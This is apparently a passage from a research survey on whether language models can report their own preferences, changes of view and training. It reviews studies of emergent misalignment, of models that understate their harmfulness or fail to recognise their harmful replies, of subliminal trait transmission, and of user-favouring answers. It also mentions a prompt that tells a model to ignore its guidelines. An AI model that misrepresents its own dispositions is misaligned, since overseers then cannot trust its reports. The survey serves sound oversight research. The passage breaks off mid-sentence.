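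A model that has to describe its attitude to risk has only a few plausible answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by training models to have preferences defined by random weights. They gave each of 100 choosers, mostly well-known characters, one type of purchase or decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed in five features, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. They scored each option by multiplying its scaled feature values by the weights and adding the results, and the chooser picked the option with the higher score.

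In one of their prompts, vacuum A has less suction than B but a longer hose and a larger dirt container. It is also slightly noisier and filters slightly better. Bourne's weights and the scaled differences in the table below are made up for illustration.

| Feature | Weight | A minus B, as a share of the full range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | −60 | −0.5 | +30 |
| Noise | −30 | +0.1 | −3 |
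| Dirt capacity | −20 | +0.4 | −8 |
| Hose reach | +70 | +0.4 | +28 |
| Filtration | +10 | +0.2 | +2 |

The total is +49, so this Bourne picks A. He prefers a long hose and weak suction. Anyone guessing from common sense would give suction a large positive weight, so a model that reports something near −60 must have learned that weight from its training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, and never showed either model the weights. They then had each model make another 50 choices per character and used a statistical model to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers judged the self-reports against the estimated weights rather than the intended ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026),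 which reuses the design, also scores a model's reports against its actual choices.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they had weighted each feature, without giving the decision itself. The context contained no earlier choices from which the models could infer their weights. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. Their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains almost none of the accuracy.

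A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights (0.54 squared). A user who relied on the reported weights would often badly misjudge a feature's importance.

The researchers next trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which means the reported weights accounted for about 55% of the variation in the correct ones. For people, the best result Plunkett and colleagues cite is about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues' work on decision weights.

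Training in reporting also improved reports about characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's information about Jean Valjean could shape both the cereal it picks for him and the reasons it reports. The two would then agree without the model having access to how it made the choice.

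All these preferences belonged to characters the models were playing, so the experiment does not quite test a model's views in its own voice. It also does not establish how the models produced their reports. The researchers say that instilling the weights may also have instilled a tendency to report them, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise suggests that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring their decisions.

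### Self-predictions after a change in behaviour

If a model has already learned to describe itself, a later change in its behaviour could leave the description out of date. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old. The researchers first trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers. In a typical question, the model had to give the second letter of the country it would have named if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". Training on 30,000 examples raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%. As a control, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on the same record of GPT-4o's behaviour, and it predicted GPT-4o's answers only 36.6% of the time.

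They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to ordinary questions. None of the questions required the model to predict anything about itself, so it got no feedback on its self-predictions. The training also changed its answers to prompts it had not seen, and the researchers tested its predictions on those prompts.

Overall, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest for questions about values, such as whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options, where 76% of predictions matched the new answer and 24% the old one. These two figures add up to 100% because the question had two possible answers and the researchers counted only cases in which the answer had changed. For predictions of the third character of an answer,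 the figures were close, at 24.9% and 18.3%.

The model's self-description had therefore changed with its behaviour, at least partly. The model cannot have relied only on facts memorised during the self-prediction training, because those facts would have described its old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

Binder and colleagues also found that Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's changes of mind. They trained Llama to predict whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" or challenged it in a similar way. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would score 50%. When predicting properties of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common result.

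Newer and larger models are not obviously better at this when nobody has trained them for it. *Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve model set-ups, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It compared how often each model said it would behave in some way under different conditions with how often it did, for example how often it gave up a correct answer in each school subject. The average correlation was 0.04. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16.

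This result is compatible with the fine-tuning experiments, which tested simpler dispositions. A model trained to gamble in every lottery has one strong tendency to report, whereas a model that gives in to pressure more often in law than in chemistry would have to know how its tendency varies by subject. Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The good results from fine-tuning may hold mainly for strong, uniform dispositions, which ordinary use may be less likely to produce.

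*Strangers to Themselves* also found that models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. When high rates of a behaviour were harmful, their estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful dispositions are therefore probably especially hard to get a model to report.

### Into emergent misalignment and back

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. A model trained only to write insecure code may also give dangerous advice or endorse violence in conversations unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is a useful test of self-description because the training examples do not show most of the behaviour that the model would have to report.

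In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) induced this change in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then reversed it. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. Then they fine-tuned these models again on the same trivia questions with correct answers, or on programming tasks with secure solutions. The original models served as the control.

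At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke responses such as insults, stereotypes and bad advice. They also asked the models whether they were harmless or harmful in four ways: as a choice between the two words, as a number from 0 to 10, as agreement with a statement about themselves, and through a choice of language like the one Betley and colleagues used. The table gives both measures, averaged over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

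| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. A rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Part of the correlation comes from the three original models, which are at or near the bottom on both measures. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.66, which is still a clear relationship, though 12 models is a small sample.

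The averages also obscure differences between models. After training on secure code, the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but its self-rated harmfulness rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.31. The full-sized GPT-4.1's self-ratings matched its behavior much more closely. Its harmfulness in the trivia condition rose from 0.07 to 0.80 and fell back to 0.18, while its self-rating went from 0 to 0.64 and back to 0.

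The models retrained on correct trivia underestimated their own harmfulness, rating it at 0.14 when it measured 0.43, but most of the gap comes from the two smaller models. The smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, was nearly as harmful after retraining as before (0.60 compared with 0.73), yet its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17.

But 0.14 and 0.43 are on different scales. For harmfulness, the researchers generated ten replies to each provocative prompt and kept only the worst, while the self-rating averages many answers about what the model is like in general. If a model gives a harmful reply to such prompts one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten replies is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This model could score high on measured harmfulness and still be right to call itself mostly harmless.

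The same problem affects the size of the recovery. If retraining cut a model's rate of harmful replies from 50% to 10%, the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful reply in ten tries would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. A self-rating that dropped by four-fifths would be accurate, but compared with that share it would seem to exaggerate the improvement. Testing whether the retrained models understated their harmfulness would require measuring the average harmfulness of their replies and asking them about the same kind of prompt, for example "How often would you give a harmful answer to requests like these?"

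A model's self-ratings also depend on how the question is worded. The trivia models rated themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number. Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it if it served their goals. These choices correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.90, so asking a model what it would do may be more informative than asking it to rate itself.

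### When the self-description does not follow

How well a model's self-rating matches its behaviour depends heavily on what the flawed examples were about. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of flawed examples. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials.

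The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. But when the researchers generated ten replies to each of 350 test questions, these versions gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When shown one of its own replies beside an invented alternative, the insecure-code version recognised its own 97% of the time if the reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

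These models had some awareness of the change. They scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on the kind of self-rating that Vaugrante and colleagues used, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A developer who asked only the two-description question would have concluded that the models were safe, but comparing self-ratings before and after training would have given some reason to look further. The result also suggests that knowing "The code I write is insecure" is separate from knowing "I am a harmful system." Betley and colleagues found a model that could report the narrow fact, but this gives little assurance that a model can report the broad one.

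A model could not safely infer the broad claim from the narrow one either, because the same training affects models differently. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), earlier researchers found no emergent misalignment when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code. In the paper's own tests, models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. Even a model that remembered its training perfectly would sometimes be wrong to conclude that it had become harmful.

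Emergent misalignment may also confuse a model about which system it is. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Nearly all also fell to about chance at telling their own news summaries from another model's. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly and consistently, but it too could no longer recognise its own summaries. A correct answer to "Who are you?" is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a model's self-description is accurate.

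### Who compared the present with the past?

In all these experiments, the models described their present state, and the researchers made any comparison with the past. Vaugrante and colleagues asked successive versions of a model "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" No version saw the answers from an earlier stage, and the retrained models were never asked whether they had once been worse. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o never claimed that anything had changed. The researchers could tell that its predictions had followed its new behaviour only because they had kept a record of the old behaviour.

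Developers could try to make up for this by asking the same question before and after training and comparing the answers. This works only if both answers are accurate, and Betley and colleagues' figures include a case where it fails. Before and after training GPT-4o on 32 examples, they gave it pairs of random lotteries and separately asked it to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chance of choosing the riskier lottery | Self-rated appetite for risk |
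|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 56% | 2.9 |
| After 32 risk-seeking examples | 98% | 57.4 |
| After 32 risk-averse examples | 10% | 2.0 |

The model's self-rating rose clearly when it shifted towards gambling. When it shifted towards caution, the rating fell by less than one point, even though the model went from choosing the riskier lottery slightly more than half the time to choosing it one time in ten. The rating had little room to fall because the original GPT-4o had wrongly rated itself as almost completely averse to risk. The cautious model's description of itself was accurate.

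## Can a model recover its earlier view and date the change?

The researchers who trained GPT-4o on 32 examples could check its earlier choices because they still had the original model. The trained model had no such copy, so it would have to work out how it would have answered without the training. It would also need some trace of the order in which it learned things to say when its view changed. Researchers have tested versions of both abilities, though mostly on simpler material than views.

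### Answering as if one did not know

People struggle to set aside what they have learned, as Fischhoff's students did when he asked them to ignore an outcome they had read. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 a similar task. They wrote 65 scenarios, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and made eight versions of each by varying the person's gender and race. A ninth version left out both details. By showing a model only this version, the researchers learned what it would have decided without knowing them.

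They then showed the models the full versions, with various instructions to set the details aside. They scored each answer by the log odds of "yes" against "no". On this scale, 0 is an even chance, and a difference of 1.34 moves a probability from 50% to 79%. The table gives the average distance from the uninformed answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
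| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer only a rewritten version without these details | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Both models' answers were furthest from the uninformed answer when they tried to imagine it, so repeating the answer they gave with no instruction would have been closer. Part of the distance may come from the extra wording, which can shift a model's answers regardless of its content. The scale also counts changes in confidence that don't change the decision, so the table doesn't show how many decisions flipped.

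Christian and Mazor's test resembles Fischhoff's test of hindsight bias, since both compare answers given while trying to ignore a fact with answers given without knowing it. Theirs is more precise because they could check each answer against what the same model says when uninformed, while Fischhoff could compare only groups of students. But the models were trying to ignore a person's race, which is not an outcome, and they had no uninformed answer from earlier in the conversation to remember, so they had to imagine not knowing.

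The errors also differ from the usual human pattern, in which the reconstructed view lies between the old one and the current one. Qwen was more inclined on average to say "yes" when it was given the details, and even more inclined when it was asked to imagine not having them. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67. When asked to answer as if the applicants' gender were unknown, it favoured female applicants by 1.95. It seems to have corrected for a bias without an accurate estimate of its size.

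Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to answer as if they did not know the details, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%, and some of the questions they sent still revealed the person's gender. The researchers therefore ran the main test with correctly edited questions and supplied the copy's answer themselves. Both models mostly adopted that answer, which brought them closer to the uninformed answer than any of the instructions had.

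Asking a fresh copy of the model requires no memory or self-knowledge, and it should recover the earlier view for many changes that happen within a conversation, because the weights stay the same. After fine-tuning, a fresh copy has the new weights too, so only a checkpoint saved before it could give the old answer.

Even a model that is given the right answer may not report it. In a second experiment, both models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, and tended to side with the user. Asking them to answer as if they did not know which party was the user reduced this tendency in GPT-4.1 but did not remove it. Christian and Mazor then supplied the verdict of a copy that did not know who the user was. GPT-4.1 followed this verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. They take this to suggest that the models sometimes favour the user knowingly.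 A simpler possibility is that the user's side of the story still influenced the final answer, much as it had without the copy's verdict.

### Going back to an earlier date

A model may also need to set aside something it learned in training. If asked to answer as of 2018, it should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew that a pandemic would delay them. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on questions of this kind by telling them to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time for facts that had changed directly, such as who was president, but about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer only indirectly, as the pandemic did.

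Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded a little over 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. However, each question had only two possible answers, and a model could find the right one by identifying the later event and leaving it out of its reasoning.

Earlier forecasts are harder to recover, because many later facts may have influenced a single probability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 200 forecasting questions that were resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and about 275 that were resolved after the latest. They told the models to use only what people knew before 2023. If the instruction had worked fully, the models should have forecast both sets equally well, but it closed 48% of the gap in performance. It worked best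 on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%).

Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. The comparison involves only two models, but question difficulty doesn't easily explain the result.

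The reasoning models had larger gaps than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067 when the researchers asked for written reasoning), even though 98.8% of their reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measured how much a model remembers about each outcome. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether its shares rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put the probability of a rise at about 0.9999. Its forecasts from news headlines predicted returns better for the companies and dates it remembered more strongly. They found no reliable sign of this effect for dates after the model's training data ended.

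A changed view is probably more like a forecast than like a single fact such as the date of the Olympics. If one identifiable fact changed the view, a model might be able to reason without that fact. But if thousands of training examples shifted the view, there may be no particular fact to leave out.

### When the first answer stays in view

Within a conversation, a model can often read its earlier answer, but seeing that answer also affects its current view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, with advice that supposedly came from another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. In this second round, they either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

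The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When it could see its first answer and the advice added nothing, it never changed. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had learned nothing new about the city. When the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

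In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, so its earlier confidence never appeared in the conversation. They did not ask it to recall how sure it had been. If it were asked and answered from its current confidence, it would tend to exaggerate how sure it was at first, the same kind of error people make about their old attitudes. Seeing its earlier answer in the conversation would not correct this error.

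When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its answer 85.0% of the time. Its context then had no record of its first choice. That record could also be missing in ordinary use if a summary of a long conversation kept the advice but dropped the original answer.

The same method could test models for hindsight bias about their own estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test that counts a shift towards the true value as hindsight bias. Researchers could adapt this test to check whether a model can recover its earlier view. They would record the model's estimate, hide it, reveal the true value and ask what the model had originally estimated. They would then compare its reply with the hidden estimate, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with people's predictions about Nixon's trips.

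### Describing an earlier checkpoint

After fine-tuning, a model usually has no earlier answer to read. In the closest test of whether a model can still describe what it was like before, Yoshida and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models questions such as whether they had become more guarded or more permissive about cyberattacks. The correct answer was "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged", depending on how the model's responses compared with the original model's.

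The researchers also trained adapters to answer these questions, using fine-tuned models whose changes they had already measured. Their own design gives the adapter two inputs, one from the original weights and one from the changes that fine-tuning made. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B.

| Test | Source model | No adapter | Always the most common training label | With adapter |
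|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 12.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma | 29.4 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 26.7 | 43.7 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma | 23.2 | 45.0 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 22.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma | 31.8 | 51.0 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would score 33.3%. A model could score this low by giving the same answer every time if that answer was rarely correct, so the result doesn't mean that the models had the truth backwards. With the adapter, they did better than always giving the most common answer, but in the hardest test the advantage was 8 points for Qwen and less than 1 for Gemma.

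Even the better results may not involve any memory of the original model. All the Qwen models started from the same original, so an adapter could learn roughly how safe that original was, estimate how safe the current model is, and compare the two. The questions also covered only the direction of the change, not what the original model would have answered.

*Strangers to Themselves* found a case in which a fine-tuned model described its earlier self by mistake. The researchers showed models groups of questions and trained them to predict how many of 100 similar questions they would answer with "yes", using rates measured before the training. The training also changed the models' behaviour. The paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B changed most, and that its predictions afterwards partly described its old behaviour. It had learned facts about that behaviour and gave them as facts about the present.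 This suggests that a developer could leave a model with a usable record of its old views by training it on a dated one, but the model would then be repeating the record rather than recovering the view for itself.

A stricter test would train two models with different starting views until they behaved the same. Suppose one model chooses the gamble in 20% of lottery questions and the other in 60%, and further training brings both to 90%. Researchers would then ask each model, in a fresh conversation, how often it chose the gamble before that training.

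| What the model does | Started at 20% | Started at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers its old view | 20% | 60% |
| Gives its current view as the old one | 90% | 90% |
| Assumes that training reversed its view | 10% | 10% |

A model's answers would depend on its starting view only if it had some trace of its own history. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many pairs of models and use unchanged models and an outside observer as controls.

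### Placing the change in time

A model could recover an old view exactly and still be unable to date the change. The best evidence that models keep any trace of timing comes from *Fresh in memory*, in which Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, in six stages. In each stage, they taught it facts about a different set of famous people, replacing every name with a made-up one that the model could not have seen before.

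The researchers then asked the model about these names and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether the model had learned about a name in the first stage or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart. The size of the activations and the model's confidence did not fully explain the result, and the researchers found the same effect in larger Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

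A probe may find information in a model that the model itself can't report. To test whether a model could report it, the researchers took one trained in two stages and trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases that this extra training had not covered, so the model can learn to use the trace in its own answers. Whether a model can do this without such training remains an open question.

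The same trace probably could not date a changed view, because it mostly reflects when the model was last trained on something, not when it was first trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on the names from an earlier stage, those names moved to the most recent position. Extra training on one stage also made its names look more recent. If a developer changed a model's view in March and trained it again on some of the same examples in June, the trace might point to June.

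Views also usually concern subjects that already appeared in a model's earlier training, whereas each of these names appeared in only one stage. In another experiment, the researchers included every name in both of two stages but taught different facts about it in each. The probe then identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time. After further training on all the data mixed together, its accuracy fell to chance, compared with about 63% after the same kind of mixed training in the original experiment. A model trained on text about gambling long before its fine-tuning on lotteries is probably closer to the experiment where names appeared in both stages.

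Even a correct answer, such as "the second stage," would give only the change's place in a sequence. The model could give a date only if someone had told it when that stage took place.

Researchers could test whether a model can date a change in its view by training several copies through the same six stages and adding the examples that change the view at a different stage in each copy. Checkpoints saved after each stage would show when the view changed, and a model that guessed at random would name the right stage one time in six. Some copies should also repeat the examples at a later stage. If those copies named the later stage, they would be reporting when they were last trained on the examples rather than when their view changed.

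## Can a model name the training that changed it?

A model could correctly place a change in the second of six training stages without identifying what happened in that stage. It cannot look up the training examples. Unless someone has trained it to answer questions about its training, it can rely only on text in its training data about how developers make language models, its current answers, and any traces the training left in its weights.

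### A story that fits every model

An assistant might explain one of its views by saying, "I was trained with human feedback," where people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of the assistant to choose gambles and another to choose guaranteed sums, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Both copies could truthfully give this explanation, so it cannot explain why only one gambles. The explanation may also be false for a particular assistant, because some laboratories generate the comparisons from written principles instead, as Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?*.

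Results from *Strangers to Themselves* suggest that general knowledge of this kind makes up much of what models say about themselves. In one test, the researchers showed each model the exact questions used to measure its behaviour and asked it to predict the result. Its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.24. When the model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, and for the average of other models' answers about themselves it was 0.35. Questions about training are probably harder than these questions about behaviour, because the training happened before the conversation and the model cannot repeat it.

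A model could also use its own answers to infer how it was trained. One that keeps choosing gambles might correctly infer that it was trained on gambles. This reasoning would fail when the change was a side effect of training on something else. When a model trained on insecure code starts giving harmful medical advice, for example, it might wrongly infer that it was trained on such advice. A developer who believed it would search the training data for harmful medical advice and find none.

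### Where the stock phrases come from

Assistants often describe themselves in set phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings." Šekrst traced these phrases through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, using checkpoints their developers had published from throughout training. The study used 66 checkpoints from pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. It also used three later versions of OLMo 2: one fine-tuned on example dialogues, one trained further to favour answers that raters preferred, and the finished assistant.

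Šekrst gave the models the same 40 test items at each point and counted how often the phrases appeared in the training text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pythia learned from the Pile, and Dolma is a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
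| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to learn to deny having feelings during pretraining, since Dolma includes some conversations with chatbots, but it didn't. After pretraining on four trillion tokens of general text, the model assigned a probability of 0.96 to "access" and 0.0013 to "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" was 0.25.

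This is a good answer to the question of which training produced a disposition, but it came from counting phrases and questioning checkpoints. The model produced its own sentence because of the example dialogues, but the sentence doesn't mention them.

Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's statement as evidence about the model. The reference condition requires that "I" refer to the model making the statement. The causation condition requires that the reported state help cause the statement, so that a different state would have led to a different statement. The pretrained models failed the reference condition. OLMo 2 spoke as an AI in the first person 765 times across its pretraining checkpoints, but in 74% of those cases the prompt had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

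For the later versions, Šekrst leaves open whether "I" refers to the model, but finds that the answers depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that these models have not met the causation condition, but does not claim that they could not. The conclusion applies equally to affirmations and denials. If training would have made a model deny being conscious whatever its internal state, the denial is no evidence about that state.

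The causation condition can also be applied to statements about training. "I was trained with human feedback" would meet it only if a model with a different history would have said something else, but the two copies of the assistant would both have said the same thing. If a developer wrote a true sentence about the training into the example dialogues, the model would probably repeat it, and might keep repeating it after further training had made it out of date.

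The models in this study had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading assistants have. But larger models' self-descriptions also vary with the question. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) surveyed 115 models from more than 25 providers. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations when asked what writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment. When a questionnaire later in the same conversations asked about their experience of writing, they responded with denials in 18.0%. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% to 85%.

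DeTure argues that training models to make such denials gives people reason to distrust everything else the models report about themselves. Šekrst explicitly declines to make a claim that broad. The survey recorded what models said but did not trace their training text, so it cannot show which training stage produced the denials or whether that stage also affected other kinds of self-report.

### Lists of numbers that teach a love of cats

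Counting phrases can find a cause only if the training text contains some sign of what it taught. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's output, which doesn't explicitly mention cats. The student sometimes acquires the obsession anyway, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

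Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. It doesn't happen with every model or trait, but one case is enough to show the problem for self-reports. If someone asks the student why it likes cats, the obvious answer, "I was trained on text about cats," is false. "I was trained on lists of numbers" is true but doesn't explain the change, since nobody would expect lists of numbers in general to make a model like cats. A complete answer would include the fact that the numbers came from a model instructed to love cats, but the student's training text doesn't include that information.

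A person reading the training data could not tell why the model came to prefer cats either. To confirm the cause, researchers would have to train another copy of the model on numbers from a teacher that was not instructed to prefer cats, and see whether that copy also came to prefer them.

### What an outside reader can find in the activations

The cat-loving student's activations reveal something about cats, although its training text does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. First, they converted these averages into the words they most strongly suggested. For a model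 trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text was unrelated to finance. Second, they added enlarged averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which pushed its writing towards the subject of its training.

The researchers gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do. GPT-5 could also ask the original and fine-tuned models up to five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. It was less accurate on the details, scoring at least 4 on a five-point scale for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them.

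One of the 33 was a student model that had learned to love cats from training on numbers. GPT-5 identified this preference without asking the student anything and received full marks, which depended only on naming what the student had learned to love. But it described the model as "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", which is wrong if it refers to the training examples. The activations seem to have shown the effect of the training, and GPT-5 then named the kind of training that would usually have that effect. The student would make the same mistake if it reasoned backwards from its own love of cats.

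Comparing activations also requires the original model. The traces may be unusually strong in these experiments because every training example was about the same thing. When Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with 4,000 unrelated ones, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left few or no traces. A view that shifted as a side effect of such training would probably be much harder to explain this way.

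### Teaching a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried training models to report what fine-tuning did to them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers fine-tune thousands of versions of one model, each on a known topic such as basketball, then train a single adapter to work with all of them. Any version with the adapter added should answer correctly when asked "What topic were you trained on?"

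In the notation used earlier, the original weights are θ₀ and the change made by fine-tuning version *i* is τᵢ. The adapter *A* is one more set of changes on top. The researchers adjust *A* to make this quantity as small as possible:

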